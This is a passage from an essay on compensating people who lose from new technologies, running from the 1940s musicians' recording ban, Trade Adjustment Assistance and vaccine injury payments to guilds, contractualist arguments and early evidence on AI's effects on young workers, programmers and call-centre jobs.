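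They also argue that people who lose income but have no political power cannot stop a technology. This is slightly overstated, since English farm labourers could not vote and still kept threshing machines out of many districts for about ten years. But the argument explains why displaced workers so rarely receive compensation. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and a machine that does their work removes that need.

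### The musicians' recording ban

When films with recorded sound arrived in the late 1920s, thousands of American musicians who had accompanied silent films in cinemas lost their jobs. A cinema could ignore a strike by its orchestra because its films now had soundtracks. Records and radio then threatened musicians' other live work.

The record companies were easier to put pressure on, because they could not make new records of a band without its players, and nearly all of those players belonged to the American Federation of Musicians. Leiter's *The Musicians and Petrillo* explains that a musician outside the union normally could not earn a living from playing, so the threat of expulsion kept members obedient.

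On 1 August 1942 the union's president, James Petrillo, stopped its members from making records. Jacobin's *When Musicians Went on Strike — and Won* (2022) puts the membership at roughly 136,000. According to DownBeat (2024), the ban covered only commercial records, so members could still play on the radio, in clubs and at concerts. Most of them therefore lost little income. One trombonist called recording "only the icing on the cake", in an account by worldhistory.us. The minority who earned good money from records bore most of the cost.

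During the ban, the companies reissued old recordings and had singers record with other singers instead of bands. Newer labels settled before the large ones because they had no old recordings to sell, according to the University of Oregon's *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes*. In October 1944 Petrillo rejected President Roosevelt's appeal to end the ban. The last major companies gave in, and the ban ended on 11 November, according to the University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942*. More than 600 labels eventually agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a union fund for live music. According to Worldhistory.us, this was the first time a union had made employers pay into a fund for workers displaced by technology.

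The fund received $4.5 million between 1943 and 1947, according to the history published by its successor, the Music Performance Trust Fund. That was about $33 per union member over five years. The union divided the money among its local branches in proportion to their membership, and the branches spent it on free public concerts. Former theatre musicians had no special claim on the money. *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), from the union's New York branch, Local 802 AFM, says that the great majority of the musicians who received money earned their living in other jobs. Many members in the big cities believed that Petrillo used the fund to get re-elected.

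In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which prohibited most payments from employers to unions and so made the union's fund illegal. Petrillo called a second recording ban that lasted nearly all of 1948. The settlement created the Music Performance Trust Fund, run by a trustee instead of the union. Together, the two bans kept musicians from making records for about a third of the 1940s.

In the 1950s these musicians rebelled. The union had extended the arrangement to films shown on television, and studios were paying the trustee 5% of their earnings from these films (*Atkinson v. Superior Court In and For County of Los Angeles*). Recording musicians in California sued, saying the royalties were their own wages, which the union had given away to pay for other people's concerts, according to the Supreme Court of California. Meanwhile the trustee sued about 40 New York musicians, along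 with record and film companies, to have the agreements upheld (*Rosenbaum v. Melnikoff*, 1958). In 1958 the US Supreme Court refused to hear appeals by the union and the companies, which had lost in California.

The recording musicians had a good case, since they had earned the royalties and given up the most work to win them. But their records also competed with live players, and the fund was supposed to help the players who lost work. The fund would have been easier to defend if it had paid those players instead of mostly part-timers.

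### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The US government ran a much larger scheme, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It began in 1962, when President Kennedy was seeking freer trade and told Congress that the workers hurt by it should not bear the full cost. The programme paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits while workers trained. A group of workers qualified if their employer had lost sales to imports, had moved production abroad, or was a supplier or customer of a firm that had. Losing a job to a machine was not a qualifying reason.

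Approved and rejected workers came from different industries, so a simple comparison of their later earnings would be misleading. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, instead compared workers whose cases went to more and less lenient investigators. The Labor Department assigned cases mainly by workload, so similar groups from the same industry could get different decisions depending on who handled their petition. Hyman measured each investigator's leniency by the share of other cases they approved, and followed about 300,000 displaced workers in government earnings records. Workers were about 6 percentage points more likely to be approved if their investigator's approval rate on other cases was 10 points higher.

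Approved workers earned roughly $10,000 less while they trained. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose petitions failed. A third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from more time in work. But their yearly earnings advantage disappeared over the ten years, except in states with longer training. Where unemployment was high, approval made workers 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 percentage points more likely to change industry.

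The $50,000 figure may be too high. It is an average for everyone approved, but an earlier evaluation by Mathematica Policy Research estimated that only 25% to 45% of eligible workers used the programme. Hyman infers that each user benefited even more. But if all the gain went to users, each would have gained between $110,000 and $200,000, or about four to seven times their yearly pay before the layoff, which is hard to believe of a short vocational course. Mathematica also compared trainees with similar people on ordinary unemployment benefits and found mostly poor results, though the trainees had to look for work in a severe recession.

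The programme stopped accepting new groups on 1 July 2022, under an expiry clause in a 2015 law. By March 2025, petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting for investigations that the U.S. Department of Labor had no power to conduct, according to its *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025). Thousands of workers who already had approval, including 1,925 at Electrolux in Tennessee, also lost their benefits because their employers had not laid them off before the deadline.

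Congress still pays for people who were already in the Trade Adjustment Assistance programme (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The programme's funding fell from $790 million in 2017 to $47 million in 2026 (U.S. Department of Labor, *Federal Unemployment Benefits and Allowances*). A bill introduced in March 2026 to revive the programme has made no progress (congress.wiki, *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act*, 2026).

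Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is an example of the commitment problem. Congress had historically linked TAA to renewals of the president's authority to negotiate trade deals, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Regulations Removed*. Supporters of a deal could therefore offer help for displaced workers in return for votes. Once the deal was in force, legislators who had accepted that offer could not take back their votes when the help ended.

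### Payment for vaccine injuries

The US vaccine injury programme has lasted since 1988. Congress created it to protect the supply of childhood vaccines, which lawsuits had threatened, and to give injured people an easier way to claim. The scheme is no-fault, so claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong, but they must show that the vaccine probably caused the injury. If the injury is on an official list and meets its conditions, the law presumes this unless the government proves otherwise.

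Federal court officials called special masters decide the claims. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents on each dose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters*. By August 2026 the programme had compensated 13,310 claims, dismissed 13,360 and paid out about $5.6 billion, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the health agency that runs the programme. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine caused the injury. For petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, the programme has compensated about two people per million doses distributed.

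Claims still take two to three years on average, and lawyers' fees and costs made up 31% of the scheme's spending in 2025. FindLaw's *Summary of Current Issues in the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, from the late 1990s, reports a cap of $250,000 on awards for a death. But families compensated by the scheme get far more than Victorian parents did when vaccination injured their children.

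### How the schemes compare

The table also includes TAA's wage insurance scheme, which paid workers aged 50 or over part of the difference between their old and new wages when they took a lower-paid job.

| Scheme | Who paid | Who qualified | How much of the loss it covered | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians' fund | Record companies, through a royalty | Musicians hired for free concerts, whether or not they had lost work | Unknown, but only about $33 per union member in 1943–47 | Since the 1940s, under a trustee from 1948 |
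| TAA retraining | Federal taxpayers | Workers displaced by foreign trade | About $50,000 in extra earnings over ten years, against a typical lifetime loss of $220,000 for long-serving workers | 1962 to 2022 for new groups |
| TAA wage insurance | Federal taxpayers | Workers aged 50 or over displaced by foreign trade | Up to half of the pay cut, for up to two years | Closed to new groups in 2022 |
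| Vaccine injury programme | A tax on each dose | People with injuries linked to a covered vaccine | An average award of about $378,000 | Since 1988 |

The musicians' fund and the vaccine programme get their money automatically from each sale of the product that does the harm, so nobody has to vote for the funding every year. The government also has a reason to keep paying for vaccine injuries, because it still needs people to accept vaccination. Trade Adjustment Assistance depended on Congress to renew it, and workers who had already lost their jobs had little to offer in return. Four schemes are too few to prove a rule. A scheme can also survive without compensating the right people, as the musicians' fund did.

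### The case against compensation

If 100,000 long-serving workers lost their jobs in a year and each lost $220,000, full compensation would cost $22 billion, about 28 times what Congress gave TAA in 2017. Critics thought even TAA cost too much. Muhlhausen's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2013), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the program's benefits "overly generous" and cited the Mathematica evaluation as evidence that its training didn't work.

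When a technology's gains exceed its losses, the size of the bill is a weak objection to compensation, because the workers bear the same cost if nobody compensates them. A better objection is that the taxes needed to fund it discourage some useful work and investment. Hyman estimated that TAA earned society a return of 9.1% a year if each dollar of tax did 25 cents of this damage, and no return if it did 75 cents. In the example of the 100 workers, 25% damage would raise the cost of compensation from 16,000 to 20,000, still well below the winners' 30,000. With a smaller surplus, the cost might exceed the winners' gains.

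Payments can also discourage people from moving to new work. Unemployment benefits reward a worker for staying out of a job, and compensation that lasts as long as a worker stays in a declining trade can keep people there. Employers may lay off more workers if they know the government will support them. These effects depend largely on what triggers the payment. For example, a buyout limited to people already in the trade on a fixed date gives newcomers no reason to join.

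Wage insurance goes further by paying people only after they find work. Liberty Street Economics, a New York Federal Reserve blog, describes the version in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), under which a worker whose pay fell from $40,000 to $32,000 a year could receive up to $4,000 a year for two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and that the programme paid for itself. But the payments were small compared with a lasting loss. A worker who took that pay cut at 50 and retired at 65 would lose $120,000 and get back $8,000.

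The objection about fairness is harder to answer. Under TAA, if two people of the same age lost the same job, one to imports and the other to a machine, only the first got help. Even among people who blamed imports, the decision could depend on which investigator received the file, which made Hyman's study possible. *The Case for Wage Insurance* (LaLonde, 2007) proposed moving money from existing programmes into insurance for workers facing a long-term fall in pay. Unemployment insurance stops when workers find a job, even if it pays much less than the old one.

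Insurance against loss of work from any cause would end the arguments over why each worker lost work. It would cost more than a scheme limited to one cause, and taxpayers would pay for losses from which particular companies had profited. But it would not depend on those companies keeping a promise. Insured workers would also lose less when a machine replaced them, so they would have less reason to oppose the machine.

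## Consent, vetoes and the cost of refusal to others

Even with good insurance, some people will refuse a new technology. How much their refusal should count depends partly on whether they can refuse it without also deciding for others.

Patients can usually refuse a treatment without denying it to others. A woman who decided in 1970 that the pill was too dangerous could stop taking it without preventing anyone else from using it. The conscience clause let English parents refuse vaccination in much the same way, though an unvaccinated child could infect others. Individual consent suits medical procedures because each refusal mostly affects the person who refuses.

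A hand-loom weaver could refuse to work a power loom, but his cloth still had to compete with cheap machine-made cloth. He could avoid that competition only by stopping other people from using the looms. Mokyr observes that if a technology's supporters and opponents could form separate societies, that would be the best solution. Since they can't, one side has to live with an outcome it dislikes.

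A whole trade can therefore give at most collective consent, through a vote, a contract or representatives. This is a weaker kind of consent because it binds people who said no and sometimes people nobody asked. The longshoremen's 1960 agreement bound both the members who voted against it and the "B" men, who had no vote.

### Vetoes and majorities

If everyone who would lose from a machine has a veto, they may block it even when its gains are large enough to compensate them all. In the earlier example, paying each of the 100 workers 160 would leave 14,000 of the machine's 30,000 gain. But each worker knows that the machine cannot be installed without his agreement, so he can ask for more. If all of them ask for 310, the total is 31,000 and the machine is no longer worth installing. They don't have to be unusually greedy to do this, since a worker who asks for only 160 leaves the rest of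 the surplus to the others. The employer also cannot tell who is exaggerating, because only the workers know how much they stand to lose.

A deal that needs everyone's consent can fail even if nobody bargains. Suppose each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing any offer, perhaps out of principle or dislike of the employer. The chance that 100 people all agree is about 37%. For 1,000 people it is less than one in 20,000.

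A majority vote solves the holdout problem but can ruin a minority. Suppose 90 people each gain 10 weeks' wages from a machine and 10 others each lose 80 weeks' wages, more than a year and a half's pay. The machine wins the vote by 90 to 10. It also passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, because the total gain of 900 weeks' wages exceeds the total loss of 800. If the 10 lost 200 weeks' wages each, the machine would fail the Kaldor-Hicks test but still win the vote.

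A separate vote among the workers who stand to lose avoids both problems, since no single worker can block the machine and outsiders cannot outvote the trade. The trade then has a veto, and it may demand too much in return for agreeing. But an employer can bargain with one union instead of thousands of individuals, as the Pacific employers did.

### Justifying a policy to each person

Contractualism offers a way to judge a policy without requiring everyone's actual consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* uses the term, in its narrow sense, for the moral theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, chiefly in *What We Owe to Each Other*. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A worker who refuses a fair offer to get a bigger one has not reasonably rejected it, so he has no veto. A majority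 also cannot override a serious complaint just by being large, because Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up.

If we compare complaints about the tomato harvester one at a time, a picker who lost $1,000 a year has a far stronger complaint than a consumer who would have missed out on $1.50 without it, however many consumers there are. This test seems to rule out the harvester and almost every other labour-saving machine, since each person who benefits usually gains little.

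But contractualists judge general principles, and a general ban on machines that displace workers would cost each person much more than $1.50, because they would lose a lifetime of cheaper food, clothing and transport. A picker would therefore find it hard to justify a ban to everyone else. He could still reasonably reject a rule that allowed the machine and left him with nothing, because compensating him would cost each consumer very little. On this reading, contractualism gives people who lose from a technology a strong claim to better terms, but usually no right to stop it.

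### Prospects or outcomes

Contractualists disagree about how to judge a policy when nobody knows in advance who will lose. Ex ante contractualists, such as the philosopher Johann Frick, compare people's prospects before the outcome is known, while ex post contractualists compare what happens to people.

Suppose a machine gives each of 100 workers a 90% chance of gaining 50 and a 10% chance of losing 300. Each worker's expected gain is 45 − 30 = 15, so nobody has a complaint beforehand. Afterwards, about ten workers have lost 300 each and the rest have gained 50 each. If we judge by outcomes, those ten have the strongest complaint.

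Judging by outcomes seems to forbid even air travel, which will sooner or later kill someone on the ground so that other people can travel quickly. But judging by prospects seems to allow too much. A policy that gave a million people a small benefit and was certain to kill one of them could improve everybody's prospects, as long as nobody knew who would die. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that judging by prospects has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and concludes that they should judge by outcomes.

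*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why the victims of a risky but useful practice should receive reasonable compensation. In the example of the 100 workers, if the 90 winners each pay 33.33, the ten losers get their 300 back and each winner still keeps 16.67. But every worker's expected gain is 15 with or without these payments, so a comparison of expected gains gives nobody a claim to them. Cautious workers might want the payments as insurance, but that doesn't mean the winners owe them. Judged by outcomes, the winners do owe the payments, because losing 300 is much worse than paying 33.33.

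This dispute matters little for the croppers, who could see beforehand that the shearing frame would replace them, so their prospects were as bad as the outcome. It matters more in the cases of vaccination, the pill and the workers in Fernandez and Rodrik's example, where people did not know beforehand which of them would lose. In such cases, it seems sensible to decide whether to go ahead based on people's prospects, and whom to compensate based on the outcomes.

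### The case for overriding reasonable opponents

The best argument against giving way to opposition that is rational for a single trade is that people work in one trade but buy from many. Imagine 50 trades, each able to block a machine that would make its members lose 10 and bring the other 49 trades a total of 30, split evenly. A trade that blocks its machine avoids losing 10, whatever the other trades do. But if all 50 do so, each also misses out on 30 from the others' machines, so they would all be better off if none could block a machine.

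The argument is weaker when losses are very unequal, because cheaper goods from 49 other trades would not make up for a worker losing their only income at forty. Still, refusals that each make sense can together make a society poorer.

The people harmed by a refusal also seldom take part in the decision. The best-documented example is Europe's craft guilds, associations of masters that held a legal monopoly over a trade in a particular area. Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, quotes a fourteenth-century Catalan writer who feared that if new tools let one shoemaker make 70 shoes a day while others made 20, he would ruin 100 or 200 others. Guilds acted on such fears by lobbying against new devices, forbidding members to use them, and boycotting workers from places that used them.

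Most townspeople were outside the guilds. Masters made up at most 5% of the inhabitants of Paris or Florence. Even in sixteenth-century London, they made up only 12% to 13%. Most guilds excluded women (apart from masters' widows), Jews, migrants and labourers. They also kept out people who could not pay the entry fee. A journeyman joining the Parisian grocers in the sixteenth century had to pay about nine years' wages. In 1742 a town court jailed a villager's wife for selling foreign nails after the local nailsmith complained.

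When governments weakened the guilds, people whom the guilds had excluded entered the trades. Some Dutch towns made guilds lower their entry barriers in the 1750s, and many poorer people, especially women, took up the trades. After France abolished its guilds in 1791, tens of thousands of men and women applied to practise trades that the guilds had controlled. These cases show the harm from excluding people more clearly than the harm from blocking machines. To show the harm from blocking machines, Ogilvie mainly compares places. By 1782, for instance, 85% of Normandy's cotton manufacturing was in small enclaves without guilds.

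Other historians think better of the guilds. *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (Epstein and Prak, 2008) collects studies showing that guilds' responses to new techniques varied. In one chapter, Francesca Trivellato asks why Venetian guilds accepted some innovations and rejected others. She notes that the number of master glassblowers on Murano rose from 162 in 1674 to more than 250 a century later, although many were then unemployed. Ogilvie accepts that some guilds adopted and even pioneered new techniques, but thinks their overall effect on innovation was negative. Her comparisons support that view, though places with and without guilds also differed in other ways.

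In *Resistance to Technology Adoption*, Desmet and Parente (2013) tried to explain when guilds would form to block machines. In their model, a machine is not worth its fixed cost in a small market, so workers have nothing to resist. In a medium-sized market it is profitable, but not enough for a firm to defeat the workers or buy them off. In a large market the firm can do either. Guilds should therefore be most common in medium-sized markets.

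Data on 1,385 guilds in 55 Italian cities roughly fit this prediction. Until the mid-eighteenth century, cities with guilds averaged about 35,000 people, and cities without them about 10,000. By 1825 the cities without guilds were the larger group. But the pattern is weaker among cities in the same state, and governments had abolished 90% of the guilds whose reason for disappearing is known. Desmet and Parente also find, though only in simulations, that society loses more from blocking a machine as the market grows. They acknowledge that their data contain no direct evidence of guilds blocking technology.

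Resistance can also harm later workers in the same trade. Desmet and Parente cite Randall's evidence that resistance to gig mills and scribbling machines was a major reason why the west of England lost its lead in woollen cloth to Yorkshire. A shearman who kept his job for several more years may have gained from resisting, but his children inherited a smaller trade. Yorkshire's croppers fought machines too, so the contrast between the two regions is less sharp than it looks.

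American iron ore mines around the Great Lakes had long faced no foreign competition in their home market, and their union contracts contained rules that kept more workers on a job than it needed. In the early 1980s Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago at much lower prices, and the unions gave up many of the rules. Output per hour of labour doubled within a few years, after changing little in the previous decade. In a 2005 study cited by Desmet and Parente, the economist James Schmitz attributed most of the gain to the new work practices. Steelmakers and their customers had been paying for the old rules. But the rules had protected jobs, and some of the gain came from employing fewer miners.

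### Opponents who were wrong

Some opponents misjudged the danger. Quinine was the first truly effective drug against malaria, but many people in seventeenth-century Britain distrusted it because they associated it with the Jesuits, a Catholic order. Mokyr recounts that Oliver Cromwell, who died of a malarial fever, refused to take it. A 1667 medical book denounced the drug for the same reason, and such resistance delayed its full acceptance by half a century. Cromwell's refusal mainly harmed himself, but the book could have deterred patients whom quinine might have saved.

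Other opponents may have misjudged their own interests. In the 1920s and 1930s, trade unions in Bombay fought changes to the machinery and management of the cotton mills. Bombay lost much of its market share to other areas, and historians have blamed the unions' militancy. If the historians are right, the unions helped destroy jobs they were trying to protect. But Mokyr also cites evidence that workers in Ahmedabad and Sholapur blocked larger spindles, so resistance may not explain why Bombay in particular did badly.

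A forecast that machines will take people's work can be right in one place and wrong in another. In 1830, English farm labourers correctly expected threshing machines to take their winter work. In the 1970s, many people expected farm machinery to cause widespread unemployment in rural Asia, but it did not.

Calestous Juma, a Harvard scholar of innovation, studied 600 years of disputes over new technologies for his 2016 book *Innovation and Its Enemies*, which shares its main title with a work by Mokyr. In The Conversation's *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, he said that people resist loss and do not oppose technologies simply out of ignorance or because the technologies are new. But his claim that resistance is driven by "perceptions, not actual evidence" is too general, since the Leeds woollen workers had counted the machines and the jobs they replaced. The claim better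 fits the early fear in Africa that mobile phones might cause cancer. Juma says this fear faded as the phones' benefits became clearer, which explains why people accepted phones but does not show whether they were safe.

Opponents can also blame a new technology for older problems. France banned printed cottons from 1686 to 1759, originally to protect its established textile trades. Crosby (2016) found that those trades were losing markets and skilled workers for other reasons, and that their attacks on the new industry helped to hide those reasons.

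### Telling fair refusal from privilege

A group's refusal deserves more weight when its members would lose a lot, cannot easily leave the trade, and had no say in the decision. It deserves less weight when it harms people outside the dispute. The English hand-loom weavers had a strong claim on the first three grounds, since they had few other job options and petitioned a Parliament that most of them could not vote for. But stopping the power loom would have kept cloth expensive for everyone.

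The American dairy industry had a weaker case against margarine. Dairy farmers were right that it threatened their sales, but they had enough political influence to get laws restricting how companies made, labelled and sold it. A Cato Institute review of Juma's book describes how the industry pressed the president of Iowa State College to suppress a pamphlet on margarine's safety. Buyers could not make an informed choice if the industry kept that information from them.

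A similar fight took place in Europe over the engine loom, which wove several ribbons at once. According to the Historisches Museum Basel, Basel's weavers reconstructed a Dutch version around 1670, and rural cottage weavers operated it. Guilds elsewhere opposed it. Ogilvie says that most European governments blocked imports of the cheap ribbons made on these looms in Basel and the Netherlands.

The ribbon makers had good reason to expect a large loss, because one engine loom could do the work of several ordinary ones. Whether they could adapt depended on their wealth. Mokyr points out that owners of water mills resisted steam engines little because they could invest in steam themselves. A rich ribbon maker could similarly have bought an engine loom where the law allowed it, but a poor one could not afford to. The guild rules that protected his job also made him more dependent on it, because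 they made it hard for him to enter another trade.

The guilds had a poor case on the other two grounds. Governments enforced their privileges in return for a share of the profits, so the guilds were not excluded from the decision. They also were not simply defending skilled workers. In Rouen, fewer than one in ten masters in the ribbon makers' guild had entered by serving an apprenticeship. More than half were masters' sons who had not served one, and about a third had entered through special privileges.

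The bans on imported ribbons raised prices for buyers and took some customers away from Basel's cottage weavers. They probably also kept similar work from country people elsewhere. Ribbon making became the Basel region's most important employer in the nineteenth century, according to the notes for the exhibition *Silk Ribbon. Capital, Art & Crisis*.

The ribbon makers could fairly have asked for time to adjust or help buying the new looms, but their losses did not justify keeping other people's ribbons out. The journeymen had a better claim to help than the masters, who ran the guild and had more money for a new loom.

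## Who expects to lose from AI, and what the evidence shows so far

Junior programmers, call-centre workers, translators, illustrators and voice actors have warned that AI will take their work. People who live near data centres expect noise and higher electricity bills. Like the croppers, they can see what the technology does, but any harm has had only four years to appear since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of their forecasts already look right, some look wrong, and it is too early to judge the rest.

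AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. His prediction runs to 2030, so he may still prove right. But SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that US unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Because the two increases are similar, the cause looks like a generally weaker job market. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear effect on employment.

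But national totals can hide large losses in a small group, and workers in their early twenties seem to be losing the most.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. They divided occupations into fifths by how exposed the work is to AI language models. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

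The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Departures of young workers fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. The dial telephone mostly hurt women who were already operators, but with AI, so far, workers are keeping their jobs and newcomers are finding it harder to get hired.

AI is not the only possible reason. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and remote work may have made employers less willing to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for several of these, comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth:

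| Adjusted for | Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap by this measure, because they tend to affect jobs such as construction, which have little exposure to AI. Earlier overhiring explains more, but mainly changes that came before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by late 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. Leaving out technology companies or computer jobs changes the result very little.

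Education is the strongest alternative explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap. Pandemic school closures may have left recent graduates less prepared for skilled work. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. With all three adjustments, the gap's margin of error includes zero.

The ADP payroll figures also overstate the national gap between the most and least exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024 that gap was about 13 points in the ADP records but only about 2 in a large government survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and disagree mainly on education, health and public administration. Applying the 19% to all young Americans would therefore be a mistake.

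The lack of hiring hasn't shown up as unemployment either. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. But an unemployment rate doesn't measure the loss to a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop.

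### A Danish study that found almost no effect

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, customer support specialists and journalists. The study linked their answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after the chatbots arrived. Two years after ChatGPT's release, it could rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2% in either direction, even for people who used chatbots every day.

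Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking the AI's output, but these tasks had not yet raised pay by a measurable amount.

The American and Danish results differ partly because they cover different people. A study of workers' pay and hours cannot detect losses to people who were never hired. The Danish records also end in December 2024, 18 months before the American ones, and the tools have improved greatly since then.

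But Humlum and Vestergaard also found the same decline in young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI in Denmark, and it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. If employers hired fewer beginners because they were using AI, the decline should be larger where they used it.

There are two possible explanations. Something else, such as remote work or a weak economy, may be hurting beginners in these occupations everywhere. Or AI may be affecting even employers that have not adopted it, because they expect to need fewer beginners soon or are losing business to rivals that use it. If workplaces that have adopted AI and those that haven't both cut junior hiring by 20%, comparing them would show no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would count that 20%, but also the effect of any other shock to exposed jobs, so neither design can separate the two explanations.

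### Junior programmers

The best evidence that AI itself reduces hiring comes from software. Simple comparisons are misleading because growing firms are more likely to buy AI tools. Firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, employed about 1.8% more software engineers afterwards, but their numbers had already been rising. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, avoid this problem by using differences in when firms were offered Copilot. Large firms that already used GitHub's other software had contracts with review dates set before Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023. Each review gave GitHub a chance to sell Copilot, so some firms heard the sales pitch earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

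Raymond and Dillon followed 5,425 firms until June 2025. A contract review raised the share of them using Copilot by 19 percentage points within a year and lowered technical hiring by about 8%. If the whole fall came from firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, their technical hiring fell by about 36%. (This is less than 8 divided by 0.19 because the estimates are in logarithms.) Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 45%. There was no detectable change in hiring for systems and infrastructure jobs, which involve less coding, or in hiring of accountants and financial analysts.

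These estimates are very imprecise, as the true fall could be from 3% to 65% in technical hiring and from 1% to 85% in junior hiring. The firms' total technical workforce had not changed detectably after a year, and some of the people they did not hire may have found work elsewhere. Still, this is much better evidence about cause than a comparison between occupations, and like the payroll records, it indicates that the loss falls on people trying to enter the trade.

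Optimists expect cheaper software to create more programming jobs. TPRI, a technology policy group at Boston University, argues that past productivity gains led to so many new products that the number of developers grew (TPRI, 2026). As with Ricardo's stockings, that happens only if demand for the product grows enough.

The number of coders is still growing, but more slowly than it used to. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) calculates how many coders there would be if they had remained a fixed share of each industry's workforce. This separates a slump in the industries that employ coders from a change in demand for coders. The paper finds that, for reasons specific to the occupation, coder employment has grown about 3% a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release. Like the payroll study, it cannot prove that AI was the reason.

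It has become harder to start a career in programming, as people predicted AI would make it, although how much AI contributed is uncertain. The forecast that AI would put most existing programmers out of work has not come true. A student who worries about finding a first programming job has good reason to, but has better options than a forty-year-old cropper had, because employers are still hiring for technical jobs that involve less coding. Someone who has just spent four years learning to program has fewer options than that student.

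Opposing AI on their own is unlikely to do these young people much good. They have no job to strike from, and nobody can tell which applicants a firm would have hired without AI. Like people in 1960 who had yet to become longshoremen, they depend on those already in the trade to bargain for them, and those workers have so far lost much less.

### Pay and sabotage

Workers who keep their jobs may fear for their pay. In *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the economist Torsten Slok suggests that AI is holding down wages without reducing the number of jobs, which could explain workers' resistance to AI.

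The evidence that AI has lowered pay is weak. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same firm, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in the more exposed jobs. The payroll figures omit bonuses, commissions and overtime, so they would not show a larger cut in those forms of pay.

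Sabotage does a worker little harm if the employer never finds out. But one person's sabotage does almost nothing to stop the technology, so it makes sense mainly as a way to protect one's own job for a while or to express anger.

### Call-centre workers

In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that some kinds of job would be "totally, totally gone" and gave customer support as the clearest example. HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* reports that he was saying something different eleven months later.

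Call-centre employment is shrinking, but slowly. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest. Before that, it had not fallen year on year in any quarter since 2009.

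In the Philippines, one of the main places foreign companies send this work, employment has grown. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports industry figures showing that contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of nearly 4% to 1.68 million. These figures also cover other outsourced office work and end before the steepest part of the global decline. The industry's original target for all outsourcing and IT services was 2.5 million workers by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million.

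Offshoring explains part of the contrast. The global decline began in rich countries, and some of their lost jobs probably moved to places like the Philippines. AI may have helped them move. Research cited by Fortune (2026) found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%, and the economist Emma Harrington suggests that language tools now make labour easier to trade between countries in the same way. An American agent could then lose a job to a Filipino worker because of AI, a loss that neither "offshoring" nor "automation" fully describes.

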